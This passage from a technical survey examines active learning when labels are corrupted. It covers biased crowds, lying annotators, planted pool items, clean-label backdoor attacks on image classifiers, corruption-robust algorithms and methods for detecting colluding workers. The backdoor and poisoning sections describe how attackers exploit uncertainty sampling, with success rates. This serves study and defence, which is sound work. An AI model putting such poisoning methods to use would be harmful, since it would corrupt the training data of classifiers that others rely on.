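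To test whether the location of errors matters, Uy reran margin sampling with evenly spread errors, at a rate that produced about as many wrong labels as in the runs with errors on hard items. If each error did more damage on a hard item, accuracy should have been higher in the new runs. Uy found no statistically reliable difference in that direction on any dataset, although accuracy on the tumour data was higher in the new runs at error rates of 2.5% and 5%. In two of the telescope comparisons, the runs with errors on hard items were more accurate, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.

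Uy does not identify the cause, but the bisection search suggests one. Suppose annotators are always right except on the 40 items either side of the true cut-off, where they guess. As the search closes in, it queries more of these items and collects many wrong labels. It still ends within 40 positions of the true cut-off, because only items in that range can be mislabelled. Honest errors of this kind tend to come late and have little effect on the result, unlike a lie about item 512.

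The result is more encouraging than the one from Al Forhad and Shi, whose neural network lost the benefit of active selection at a moderate error rate. However, Uy kept the chance of a flip below 45% on every item, so the simulated annotators were more likely to be right than wrong even on the hardest cases. The experiment therefore covers errors caused by slips and difficulty, but not by bias that annotators share.

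### Collecting more labels from a biased crowd

A shared bias makes the learner's own measurements misleading. In the bisection search, a learner that stops after four queries and guesses the middle of the remaining range, 288, is 32 positions from the truth. The remaining six queries take it to 296, which is 40 positions away. But accuracy measured against the crowd's labels appears to rise from 99.2% to 100%.

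Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found this pattern in two larger experiments. They define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label Ỹ and the label of interest Y* that is more common in one group than in another:

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀),

where G is group membership and g₀ is the group in question. Whether a dataset has label bias depends on what Y* is supposed to be, so nobody can establish it from the recorded labels alone.

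One experiment used records from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. Recorded income is a biased label if the model is meant to predict something like the pay that people's skills deserve. To simulate that case, Li and colleagues created a second set of labels by switching randomly chosen women from low to high until both sexes had the same share of high labels. The learner saw only the recorded incomes. It started with ten labelled people and acquired labels one at a time, up to a budget of 200.

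The other experiment used real crowd workers' labels for 1,471 tweets. About ten workers, from a pool of 170 on Mechanical Turk, had judged whether each tweet was offensive. Earlier research had found that annotators are more likely to call a tweet offensive if it is in African American English, where some words that are slurs when outsiders use them have other meanings. For each tweet, Li and colleagues gave the learner the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between the two dialects. The reference labels were majority votes from an earlier project that had told its workers to judge each tweet in context. The learner began with ten tweets and acquired ten more in each of 60 rounds.

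They compared five selection rules. Two were random selection and uncertainty sampling. The other three were designed to reduce differences between groups:

- Adaptive sampling checks which group the model currently serves worse. With a set probability it draws the next item from that group, and otherwise from the whole pool.
- A variant makes the same choice of group but then picks the most uncertain item in it.
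- Fair active learning scores each item on a mixture of its entropy and the improvement in fairness expected from labelling it.

Li and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data. As the learner acquired more data, the difference in accuracy between groups shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the reference labels. The model was really less accurate for women and for tweets in African American English, but the biased labels made it appear less accurate for men and for tweets in other dialects. All five rules showed similar patterns.

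This confusion matters most for rules that choose queries by measured accuracy. In an invented example, a crowd mislabels 30% of tweets in African American English and 5% of the others, and a model reproduces the crowd's answers on 95% of the first group and 90% of the second. If the model's disagreements with the crowd are unrelated to the crowd's mistakes, its true accuracy is 68% on African American English and 86% on the rest. Adaptive sampling relies on the measured 95% and 90%, so it directs extra queries to the other tweets, where the model is already more accurate. The labels it collects for African American English also carry the crowd's bias.

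A team that compared selection rules on the crowd's biased labels would also have chosen the wrong one for minimising the accuracy gap between groups. In both experiments, uncertainty sampling appeared to have the smallest gap of the five rules, but by the reference labels it had the largest.

Since random selection also produced the widening gap, the results do not show that active learning is the main cause. The experiments were also designed to make the problem visible. The census bias was simulated, and the tweet labels came from the most biased worker available in each case, so they were more biased than a typical crowd's. But Li and colleagues point out that the true gap for the tweets may be larger than the one they measured, because the reference labels also came from crowd workers and may contain some of the same bias.

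### Why the timing and target of a lie matter

A hostile annotator gains from the same feedback between labels and queries, but can choose when to use it. An early lie makes up a larger share of the model's training labels, since one false label is 5% of 20 but only 0.05% of 2,000. In active learning it also affects which labels come later, as in the search that ended at 512. Noise-tolerant learners retain more candidates and can recover from some lies, within limits that depend on the total amount of corruption.

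Early lies can also distort the learner's ratings of its annotators. Suppose a program scores annotators by how often they agree with the current model. After the lie about item 512, the model labels items 257 to 511 negative. An honest annotator who correctly labelled any of these items positive would lose points, while the liar's record would look perfect. If the program then sends more queries to its highest-scoring annotators, it will favour the liar.

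The choice of item matters because some labels affect many more predictions than others. The first label in a group of 500 nearly identical pages may decide how the model classifies all of them, while a label for a page unlike any other may change nothing else. In passive learning, an attacker has to work out which items are influential in order to target them. Active learning already selects the items whose labels are likely to be most informative, so even a vandal who lies at random will tend to mislabel influential ones. In the bisection search, a single false answer at a random point causes the learner to misclassify 5% of the pool on average, compared with the 1% or 2% that typically results from an unlucky flip in passive learning.

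How the platform assigns work limits what a liar can do. If 10% of a large crowd lie on every query, and the platform randomly assigns five of its members to each item, the ten majority votes are all correct with probability 0.92. The probability is the same for honest annotators who make mistakes 10% of the time. The liars do better if they can choose their tasks, arrive in a group while the labelled set is still small, or lie only on items that matter.

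### Attacks that plant items in the pool

An attacker can influence the labels without being an annotator. Many projects fill their pools with outside material, such as web pages, uploaded images or user reports. An outsider can contribute items that the selection rule is likely to pick and that will teach the model something harmful once they are labelled. The annotators may label these items correctly, in which case majority votes, test questions and reliability scores won't detect the attack.

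Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) drew early attention to the danger in *Adversarial Active Learning*. Their attack aims to lower the classifier's overall accuracy by planting items that are hard for it to classify. David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), a group under a different Miller, argue in *Adversarial Learning* that the attack appears to work only if the annotators mislabel the planted items. A later review by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis describes it in the same way. The 2017 paper also objects that the attacker must know the classifier exactly after every round, as well as the true distribution of the data, which even the learner doesn't know.

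David Miller and colleagues then tested whether planted items can do harm when every label is correct. Their attacker could see the labelled data, the pool and the current classifier, and added one item per round. On artificial data with two features, the planted items made a learner that used uncertainty sampling less accurate for about the first 15 queries, after which it recovered. By then the classifier's boundary was nearly right, and correct labels for items close to it could even help. The researchers expect that wrong labels would have made the damage last.

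The delay was much longer when the task was to tell handwritten fives from sixes in 784-pixel images. Uncertainty sampling was the best selection rule without the attack but the worst with it, and rules that chose some queries in another way did better under attack. However, some of the planted images looked like a five on top of a six, and a classifier trained on the full dataset labelled them. A person might well refuse to label such an image.

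Later attacks have a narrower aim. A backdoor attack trains a model to give one particular answer whenever an input contains a hidden pattern, without changing its other answers. Someone might use one to get banned advertisements past an automatic filter. In the "clean-label" version, the planted images are correctly labelled and the pattern is faint enough to escape notice.

Tests with real annotators suggest that people label such images as the attacker hopes. In June 2020, researchers sent 1,000 images, 210 of them carrying a faint pattern, through Amazon's SageMaker labelling service to workers on Mechanical Turk. All the planted images met the service's default criterion for human labelling. Workers gave them the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time, close to the 99.1% accuracy on ordinary images. In separate simulations, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time on a large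 image classifier, although planted images made up less than 0.1% of its training data. It was less reliable on smaller images, averaging 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN. The attackers needed no inside knowledge of the classifier, but they had to be able to send it inputs, with a limit of about 520,000 in the main tests. The researchers attacked their own model and did not retrain it on the labels from the SageMaker test.

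Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured how much the selection rule contributes. They drew pools from three image datasets and planted clean-label images that made up 0.5% or 1% of each pool. The learner labelled a tenth of the pool over ten rounds, using one of three forms of uncertainty sampling or random selection. In the attacker's best case, the finished model gave the chosen answer to 94% of test images containing the pattern.

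Their results for CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the pool planted, are more modest:

| Selection rule | Planted images selected | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 16% |
| Margin | 36% | 30% |
| Entropy | 89% | 44% |
| Least confidence | 96% | 48% |

Random selection picked about a tenth of the planted images, as expected when labelling a tenth of the pool. Entropy sampling picked nearly all of them, so they made up about 4.5% of the labelled data, compared with 0.5% of the pool. It selected them for the same reason it selects items with random labels, which is that they made the model uncertain. It selected most of them in the first round. After the model trained on the new labels, the set of images it was uncertain about changed somewhat, and the remaining planted images became much less likely to be selected.

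The attack did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so routine monitoring would probably not reveal it. But one of the two kinds of hidden pattern that Zhi and colleagues tried was largely ineffective. The labels came from the datasets, so the experiments did not test whether a human annotator would notice anything odd. The attacker also needed full access to the model. When the researchers prepared the images on one model and planted them in the pool of another, uncertainty sampling selected them no more often than random selection did, and the backdoor worked no better. Even models of similar accuracy were uncertain about different images.

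## How much label corruption can an active learner survive?

A bisection search can fail after a single wrong label because it never reconsiders a position it has ruled out. Noise-tolerant learners can withstand some wrong labels, and theorists have worked out how many. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies an adversary who corrupts labels without the learner knowing how many or when. The learner sees n randomly drawn items one at a time and immediately decides whether to query each one. It must pick a binary classifier from a fixed list of candidates.

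### The corruption budget

Let p*(x) be the probability that the honest labelling process calls item x positive, and let p_t(x) be the same probability at step t, after any interference. The corruption at step t is the largest shift on any item,

c_t = max over x of |p*(x) − p_t(x)|,

and the corruption budget C is the sum of c_t over all n steps. If honest labels are always correct and an adversary flips every label for 1,000 steps, C is 1,000. An adversary who shifts the label probabilities by 0.01 for 100,000 steps spends the same amount.

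R* is the error rate of the best candidate classifier on honestly labelled items. Chen and colleagues measure success by extra error, which is the chosen classifier's error rate minus R*.

Passive learning provides the benchmark. The learner labels all n items and picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest labels. If C is at most n/8, its extra error is of the order of

ε + R*C/n,

where ε is the error that comes from having a limited sample. It shrinks as n grows.

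R* appears in the formula because only the items on which two classifiers disagree can make their error rates differ. Corrupted labels on other items affect both error rates equally. If a candidate and the best classifier disagree on a share ρ of items, corruption can shift the comparison between them by at most 2ρC/n, and two classifiers with low error rates can't disagree often. When R* is zero, an average shift of less than one half leaves the correct label more likely than the wrong one on every item, so with enough labels the best classifier still has the lowest measured error rate.

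For a stream of 100,000 items with C = 1,000 and R* = 0.05, R*C/n is 0.0005, which the theorem multiplies by 8 to give 0.004. With 1,024 candidates and 95% confidence, the sampling terms add about 0.007. The passive learner, which requires paying for all 100,000 labels, therefore has an error at most 1.1 percentage points above the best possible.

### Discarding classifiers with a wider margin

RobustCAL, the standard noise-tolerant version of CAL, queries an item only if the surviving candidates disagree about it. At checkpoints spaced further and further apart, it permanently discards any candidate whose record trails the best so far by more than a threshold. The threshold allows for bad luck in sampling, so it shrinks towards zero as the stream goes on.

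Chen and colleagues construct a case in which this shrinking threshold makes RobustCAL permanently discard the better classifier. In one version, 64% of pages are so ambiguous that honest annotators split evenly over them, and the rest are plainly news. Classifier A calls every page news and is wrong 32% of the time. Classifier B calls the ambiguous pages "not news", along with a group of plain news pages that makes up 1% of the total, so it is wrong 33% of the time. An adversary then lowers the chance of a "news" answer on ambiguous pages from 16/32 to 15/32, which makes A appear to be wrong 34% of the time and B only 31%. Once the threshold drops below three points, RobustCAL discards A. If the adversary then stops, a passive learner eventually recovers, but RobustCAL can't.

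Adding ρ/2 to the threshold fixes this, where ρ is the share of items so far on which the two classifiers disagree. A and B disagree on 65% of pages, so the new threshold never falls much below 32 points and the learner keeps A. The choice of ρ/2 follows from the earlier bound. If corruption never exceeds one eighth of the items seen so far, it can shift a comparison by at most ρ/4, and the other ρ/4 covers errors in estimating ρ.

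The wider margin keeps more candidates, but Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't require many more labels. As long as the one-eighth condition holds at every checkpoint, the modified RobustCAL has extra error of the same order as passive learning. It requests on the order of R*n labels, or 5,000 out of 100,000 in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

That count also assumes a small disagreement coefficient, θ, which is the share of items on which classifiers close to the best one disagree, divided by how far they are from it. For a cut-off in the middle of a scale, classifiers within 1% of the best disagree on 2% of items, so θ is 2. For small rectangles, θ can be very large. Newer work has weakened this dependence for labels that are noisy but come from a fixed distribution. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents a learner that uses at most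 about log |H| times as many queries as the best possible one, where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes θ from the leading term of the query count. For any set of candidates, that term is smaller than the passive count by a factor proportional to R*.

### Corruption at the start

The one-eighth condition has to hold throughout the stream, so an adversary can break it by flipping a small share of the labels early. In the earlier search for a cut-off at 256 among 1,024 items, where honest labels are always correct, suppose an adversary flips the first 1,000 labels in a stream of 100,000 and then stops. The flipped labels are 1% of the full stream, but 100% of the labels so far when the thousandth item arrives.

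At that point the true cut-off contradicts every label, while a cut-off of 1,023 contradicts only about a quarter of them, so the true cut-off's error rate is about 0.75 higher. With 1,024 candidates and 95% confidence, even the widened threshold at a checkpoint there is only about 0.58, so RobustCAL discards the true cut-off. The 99,000 correct labels still available can't restore it. A passive learner would choose the true cut-off, 256, because it contradicts only the 1,000 flipped labels in the whole stream.

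### Lowering query probabilities

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CALruption, never discards a candidate. It gives candidates that look bad less influence over the choice of queries, and keeps checking whether to restore that influence.

CALruption divides the stream into epochs, each four times as long as the one before. At the start of each epoch, it fixes the probability q(x) of querying each item x. In the first epoch, q(x) is 1 for every item. The algorithm weights each answer by 1/q(x) so that rarely queried items keep their share of the total. A label it had a one-in-ten chance of requesting counts ten times. A few heavily weighted labels could distort an ordinary average, so CALruption uses an estimator that limits the influence of extreme values.

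At the end of the epoch, it estimates each candidate's gap, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best. It then sorts the candidates into nested layers, with gaps of at most 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The next query probability for x is

q(x) = max of ρ(h, h′) × (s/g)²,

taken over all pairs of candidates h and h′ that disagree about x. Here ρ(h, h′) is the share of items on which the pair disagrees, g is the gap limit of the narrowest layer containing both, and s is the size of gap that the next epoch aims to resolve.

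Suppose s is 1/16 and two candidate classifiers disagree on 40% of items. If both are in the layer with gaps up to 1/8, the items they dispute get a query probability of at least 0.4 × (1/2)², or 0.1. If one looks so bad that the narrowest layer containing both allows gaps up to 1/2, the pair contributes only 0.4 × (1/8)², or 1/160. Over a long epoch, even this small probability produces enough labels to restore a good classifier that annotators' early lies had made look bad.

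The lengthening epochs help too. The error bound for a gap estimate includes a term proportional to the corruption so far divided by the length of the current epoch, so each clean epoch cuts that term to a quarter.

CALruption's extra error is at most ε + 24C/n, however the adversary distributes the corruption. If no epoch has corruption above 1/32 of its length, the bound improves to ε + 24R*C/n. The number of labels is of the order of (R*)²n + C, again ignoring logarithms and assuming a small θ. With C/n = 0.01 and R* = 0.05, the guarantees compare as follows:

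| Learner | Condition on corruption | Extra error beyond ε, by order | Value | Value with the proven constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | At most 1/8 of the whole stream | R*C/n | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| Modified RobustCAL | At most 1/8 at every checkpoint | R*C/n | 0.0005 | Constant not specified |
| CALruption, spread-out corruption | At most 1/32 of every epoch | R*C/n | 0.0005 | 0.012 |
| CALruption, any corruption | None | C/n | 0.01 | 0.24 |

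Ignoring constants, losing control over the timing of corruption raises the bound on extra error by a factor of about 20. With the constant included, the proven bound is 24 percentage points of extra error, for a classifier that could have been wrong only 5% of the time. The actual damage may be far smaller, since constants in such proofs are usually generous, but the bound is too loose to certify a real project.

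A bigger obstacle is that the theorem requires a stream of at least 72β/ε² items, where β is above 10,240. That is at least 737,280 items even for a useless ε of 1, and nearly 300 million for an ε of 0.05. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a stream of 100,000. The values in the table show how the bounds scale, but would apply only to a much longer stream with the same proportions.

Leaving constants aside, CALruption needs on the order of 1/ε² unlabelled items, while RobustCAL needs R*/ε² + 1/ε. At R* = 0.05 and a small ε, CALruption needs about 20 times as many. Unlabelled items are often cheap, but if corruption continues at a steady rate, a stream 20 times as long also contains 20 times as much corruption, and the label count depends on C. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the longer stream. Computation also limits CALruption, because it compares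 every pair of candidates. Just 1,024 cut-offs give 523,776 pairs, and nobody can list the candidates for a neural network.

### Benign corruption and honest error

Chen and colleagues call corruption benign when it stays below a fixed fraction throughout, and they treat everything else as the general case. The distinction depends on the timing of the errors, not the annotator's intent. By this definition, a vandal who flips a random 3% of labels from start to finish causes benign corruption, while an honest crowd that misreads the guidelines for the first 1,000 items, until someone corrects the mistake, does not.

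Slips and low skill fit the benign case well, but shared bias doesn't, because c_t is the largest shift on any item. Suppose 1% of pages are satire, and the crowd calls them news 60% of the time. If p* is the truth, c_t is at least 0.6 at every step, even when the arriving page isn't satire. C is then at least 0.6n, far beyond one eighth, and CALruption's bound on the extra error exceeds 14, which is meaningless because that error can't be more than 1.

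Alternatively, p* can stand for what this crowd normally answers. C then falls to zero and all the guarantees hold, but they now ensure that the classifier is good at predicting the crowd's answers, including the wrong ones.

This dilemma does not arise with independent errors. If annotators mislabel every item less than half the time, an analyst can include their errors in p*. That raises R*, but the correct rule remains the best candidate, provided it is on the list. A bias that makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one can change which candidate is best.

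The same way of counting overstates some attacks. If every answer comes from an annotator who lies only about pages mentioning one company, c_t is 1 at every step and C equals n, even though few of the labels may be false.

### Adversaries who see the question

The first version of *Corruption Robust Active Learning* covers only an adversary who plans all the corruption in advance. The published version by Chen and colleagues extends CALruption to an adversary who reacts to everything that has happened so far. This adversary must still commit to each corruption before seeing the next item, whereas a real annotator sees the item first.

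An older line of work allows for that. In the game of Twenty Questions with a liar, one player thinks of one of N numbers and may answer a fraction r of the questions falsely, while the other has to identify the number with certainty. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that the tolerable fraction depends on the rules:

- If lies may never exceed a fraction r of the answers given so far, the questioner can win whenever r is below 1/2.
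- If the rule limits only the total number of lies, r has to be below 1/3.
- If the liar sees all the questions before answering any, r has to be below 1/4.

The drop from 1/2 to 1/3 resembles the step from benign to general corruption, because in both cases the adversary can now bunch its lies together.

Spencer and Winkler let the questioner ask any yes-or-no question. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, restrict the questions to "Is the number below y?", which is exactly what a label reveals in a search for a cut-off. The 1/3 threshold survives, and

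8 log₂ N / (1 − 3r)²

questions are enough. With 1,024 positions and r = 10%, that is 164 questions, during which the liar can place 16 lies anywhere. At r = 30% it is 8,000.

The questioner narrows an interval as bisection does, but repeatedly rechecks its endpoints. When a new answer contradicts earlier ones, the questioner discards the contradictory group, usually three answers. At least one of the three must be a lie, so a liar limited to less than a third of the answers runs out of lies before the questions end.

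The questioner in this game benefits from choosing questions in response to earlier answers. If the questioner has to submit all the cut-off questions in advance, the liar can concentrate the lies on a single one, and the questioner can win only when there are about 1/(2r) positions or fewer, which is about five at r = 10%. Any active learner can likewise use some of the labels it saves to recheck answers, though this doesn't help against a bias that annotators share.

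*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of tolerating a fixed number of lies to general classifiers. The adversary can corrupt a fraction η of a pool of m items, changing both the items and their labels, and effectively knows which ones the learner will query, so every corrupted item can be one that the learner queries. The learner goes through the pool in order and discards a candidate classifier only after it has contradicted more than ηm of the labels received. If some candidate is perfect on clean data, it contradicts at most ηm labels and so always survives. At the end, the learner predicts a label only where all the surviving candidates agree, and abstains elsewhere.

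Every label the learner does predict is correct, as long as the adversary stays within η. The number of queries is on the order of θ(ηm + d), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the set of candidates and equals 1 for cut-offs. For a pool of m = 100,000 items and η = 1%, the learner tolerates 1,000 contradictions and needs roughly 2,000 queries, multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. It can't use far fewer queries, because the adversary can make the first 1,000 answers false. The surviving candidates are wrong on at most about 2% of items, so for a cut-off in the middle of the scale, the learner abstains on at most about 4%.

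Unlike CALruption, this guarantee requires the project to know η. It also treats shared bias more sensibly, because it counts only the items that are actually mislabelled. The earlier crowd, for example, placed the cut-off at 296 instead of 256. With η set to 4%, the learner keeps both cut-offs as candidates and abstains on the 40 disputed items. The method helps little against widespread bias. If the crowd's majority is wrong on 23% of items, as in Galaxy Zoo 2, the learner may have to keep candidates that are wrong on up to 46%, and it could end up abstaining on almost every item.

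Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a passive learner can do any task against an adversary who has seen the sample that it can do against one who hasn't. The learner collects a larger sample, by a polynomial factor, and trains on a random part of it, so the adversary can't tell which items the learner will use. The theorem concerns learning from samples, whereas an active learner's queries reveal which items it will use. Trusted labels help in that case. Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, show that when the learner has an accurate labeller, adding a totally misleading one doesn't raise the order of the number of accurate labels needed.

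### Linear separators

RobustCAL and CALruption become impractical when there are many candidates. In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) avoid this problem for linear separators, an important family of classifiers. A linear separator multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the item positive if the sum is above zero. Its boundary is flat and passes through the centre of the data.

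They consider two adversaries. One chooses in advance which labels will be wrong, up to a share η of all items. The other, called malicious, gets to replace each item with probability η. It invents both the item's features and its label, and can react to the algorithm's current state. For either adversary, their algorithm reaches an error of ε in polynomial time if η is below a constant fraction of ε. Against the malicious adversary, no learner could tolerate an η more than a constant factor higher, since Kearns and Li had shown that an error of ε is unattainable once η exceeds ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.8% for an error of 5%.

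The algorithm starts with a rough separator and requests labels only for items in a band around its boundary. It fits a new separator to those labels, staying close to the old one, then narrows the band and repeats. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor, so the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by 100. Against the malicious adversary, the algorithm also gives outliers less weight in each round, because a single invented item with huge feature values could otherwise outweigh many honest ones.

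The shrinking band also explains the limit on η. If 0.1% of all labels are wrong, the adversary can put every wrong label inside the band. When the band holds 10% of the items, at most 1% of its labels are wrong. When it holds 1%, up to 10% can be wrong, and at 0.2%, half can be wrong, which makes further queries worthless. An active learner concentrates its queries in the region where a fixed number of errors does the most harm, so it has to stop narrowing the band before that point.

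These guarantees hold when the data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such distributions have the same spread in every direction and include the standard bell curve. Real features rarely fit this description without preprocessing. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) drops the requirement that the boundary pass through the centre, and achieves an error within a constant factor of the best separator's on bell-shaped data. But its learner invents the items it queries, and people may be unable to label them.

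Because η is a share of items, a bias that annotators share adds to it only through the items they mislabel. If a crowd always mislabels the same 1% of items, η is 1%, whereas Chen and colleagues' C would equal n. If 1% is small enough for the theorem to apply, Awasthi and colleagues' learner ends with an error of at most a constant multiple of 1%. More labels from the same crowd won't necessarily reduce that error, because a slightly wrong separator may fit them perfectly, as the wrong cut-off fitted the biased answers in the bisection search.

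## Can the labels show which kind of error is present?

Whether a project should retrain its annotators or remove them depends on whether their errors come from a shared bias or from sabotage. Labels alone can't always distinguish the two because, as Steinhardt and colleagues pointed out, liars can copy the honest annotators' pattern with the items shuffled. Suppose four honest annotators, four liars and two people who click at random label six pages. The liars agree to swap pages 1 and 4, labelling each as an honest annotator would label the other.

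| Group | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 | Page 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest annotators | News | News | News | Other | Other | Other |
| Four liars | Other | News | News | News | Other | Other |

The raters within each group agree with one another, and each group labels three pages as news. The page numbers are arbitrary, and swapping pages 1 and 4 turns each row into the other. A method that looks only at labels and picks the honest group here would therefore pick the liars if the two groups swapped roles. The same argument applies whenever fewer than half of the raters are reliable. In this example, one trusted label for page 1 is enough to show which group is honest.

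Training a classifier on the pages' content gives slightly more evidence about the kind of error, because randomly shuffled labels have no pattern for it to learn. But hostile annotators can swap whole categories, such as satire and business news, and the classifier can then learn their labels as easily as honest ones.

The problem remains even when most of the crowd is honest, because each item gets only a few labels. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) considers k liars who know the honest workers' answers. If all the honest labels for a set of items come from at most k people, then for some set of true answers the liars can make at least half of those items come out wrong under any aggregation method that has no prior information about the workers or the items. For example, if only three honest people in a crowd of 100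 label a given set of 40 items, three liars can make at least 20 of those items come out wrong. This holds even though the theorem assumes that honest workers never make mistakes.

### When the dissenters are right

Labels alone also can't show whether the majority is honestly mistaken or the minority is hostile. Suppose ten annotators label pages from an unfamiliar website, and seven call them news while three don't. The site may be satire that fooled the seven but not the three, who read it carefully. Or it may be a real local newspaper, and a rival is paying the three to mislabel it. The labels are identical in both cases, so a method that assumes the majority is honest will flag the three dissenters either way. If the site is satire, the method removes the only annotators who were right.

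Detection methods differ in what they measure, but most of them rely on this assumption at some point.

### Counting conflicts

Jagabathula and colleagues penalise workers more when fewer others give the same answer. Their method ignores items on which everyone agrees. On each disputed item, each answer carries a penalty of 1, split equally among the workers who gave it. If nine people call a page news and one doesn't, the nine get 0.11 each and the dissenter gets 1. A worker's score is the average penalty over their disputed items. On the unfamiliar website, whichever group is right, each of the seven gets 0.14 per page and each of the three gets 0.33.

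This "soft" penalty suits liars with a fixed habit, such as always giving the same answer. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), a longer version of the work, gives an example of liars who plan their answers to avoid it and all pass as honest. The paper therefore also offers a "hard" penalty. In each dispute, one worker on each side takes the whole penalty. The method spreads these penalties as evenly as it can, then totals them for each worker. Over 21 pages from the website, each of the three dissenters would receive seven penalties and each of the seven others three.

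The 2014 paper tested both versions on a simulated crowd of 100, of whom about 30 were hostile. The honest workers never made a mistake. The method removed the 15 workers with the highest penalties, and the share of these who were hostile depended on how many items the hostile workers had labelled:

| Hostile behaviour | Hostile workers label few items | Hostile workers label many items |
|---|---|---|
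| Random answers | 82% | 82% |
| Always the wrong answer | 93% | 59% |
| Always the same answer | 81% | 62% |

Removing people at random would have scored about 30%, so the penalties are informative. But in the worst case, about six of the 15 people removed were honest workers with perfect records.

Jagabathula and colleagues also tried the method on five real datasets. On one set of judgments about whether documents were relevant to a topic, removing three workers raised majority vote's accuracy from 74.1% to 81.4%. On photographs of two kinds of bird, removing up to ten workers didn't improve majority vote. These are the best results for any number of removals up to ten, and a project without the true labels could not have known how many workers to remove. The researchers describe some workers in the bird dataset as malicious because they got most of the birds wrong, though workers who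 had honestly mixed up the two names would have given the same labels.

Labels make it hard to distinguish an honest minority with a common viewpoint from adversaries. The 2017 paper assumes that most workers are honest and classifies outliers as adversaries. Where the truth is subjective, it defines the truth as the majority opinion, so the minority's answers count as errors.

### Comparing rates of agreement

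Kleindessner and Awasthi look at how often each pair of workers agrees. On a two-class task, if workers j and k have average error rates ε_j and ε_k, then

Pr(j and k agree) = 1 − ε_j − ε_k + 2ε_jε_k + 2Cov_jk,

where Cov_jk measures how far their chances of error rise and fall together from item to item. A one-coin worker is equally likely to err on every item, so the covariance with anyone else is zero. Two such workers with 20% error agree on 68% of items. If two workers with the same error rate agree on 90%, their covariance is 0.11, and they are getting the same items wrong.

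The labels give the agreement rates between workers, but these are too few to determine both the error rates and the covariances. Kleindessner and Awasthi add the condition that at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers (12 in a crowd of 20) follow the one-coin model and are right more than half the time. The agreement rates among any three of those workers determine their error rates, and everyone else's can then be calculated. It isn't known in advance which workers meet the condition, so the algorithm tries many groups of three. A random three are all one-coin workers more than one time in eight, so 23 random tries include such a group with 95% probability. The algorithm then looks for a solution in which more than half of the crowd has covariances close to zero.

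Under that condition there is at most one solution. If exactly half of the workers follow the one-coin model, the method can fail in the way the permutation argument predicts. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case with two solutions that differ in which half of the crowd is accurate and independent.

Their method handles nearly any kind of collusion, but a consistent bias can make the wrong annotators meet its condition. Suppose 14 of 20 annotators always label satire as news, and the other six never do. If we treat the answer of the 14 as the truth, their remaining errors are independent, so their covariances are zero. The six now appear to make errors together, all on satire. This solution meets every condition, and only one solution can, so the algorithm must return it.

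The effect on the six then depends on how the project counts votes. Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest two ways. One ignores every worker who doesn't appear to follow the one-coin model, which would exclude all of the six's votes. The other gives each worker a weight of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the worker's estimated error rate. If satire is 5% of the pages and everyone also slips on 10% of pages, the six get a weight of 0.72 and the others get 0.80. Weighting is far less harsh than exclusion, although the six still lose every vote on satire.

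### Looking for structure in the agreement table

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis) starts from the same agreement rates but allows more than two classes and lets each honest annotator have a full confusion matrix. With K classes, that matrix has K² entries, which the method scales by how common each class is. The agreement rate between two honest annotators is the sum of the products of their corresponding scaled entries. Sixty annotators form 1,770 pairs, but if there are three classes and everyone is honest, nine numbers per annotator determine all the agreement rates. When a group coordinates its answers, its agreement rates usually don't fit this structure.

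The algorithm splits the annotators into two clusters according to how well the columns of the table fit together. It then needs outside information to decide which cluster is honest. The project team can assume that the larger cluster is honest, or it can name one annotator it trusts and accept the cluster containing that person. Naming one person can work even when most of the crowd is hostile, because it settles which annotators to trust, as the requester's own ratings do for Steinhardt and colleagues.

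Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 annotators who each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items. Colluders gave the same wrong answer on some items. On the rest, one type answered correctly and another made mistakes like an ordinary annotator. With 30% of the crowd colluding, the algorithm detected the first type almost perfectly. It also detected the second type when they corrupted many items, but when they corrupted few, it put all 60 annotators in one cluster and detected no attack. The tests on six real datasets also used conspicuous attacks, in which the added colluders gave false answers on 50% or 90% of the items.

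Lies about 0.5% of items are much harder to detect. Two annotators in the simulation shared about 200 items. If they normally agreed 70% of the time, chance alone would move their measured agreement rate by about three percentage points either way. Joint lies on 0.5% of items would move it by half a point at most. Averaging over many pairs helps, but only if the people running the project already know which pairs to average.

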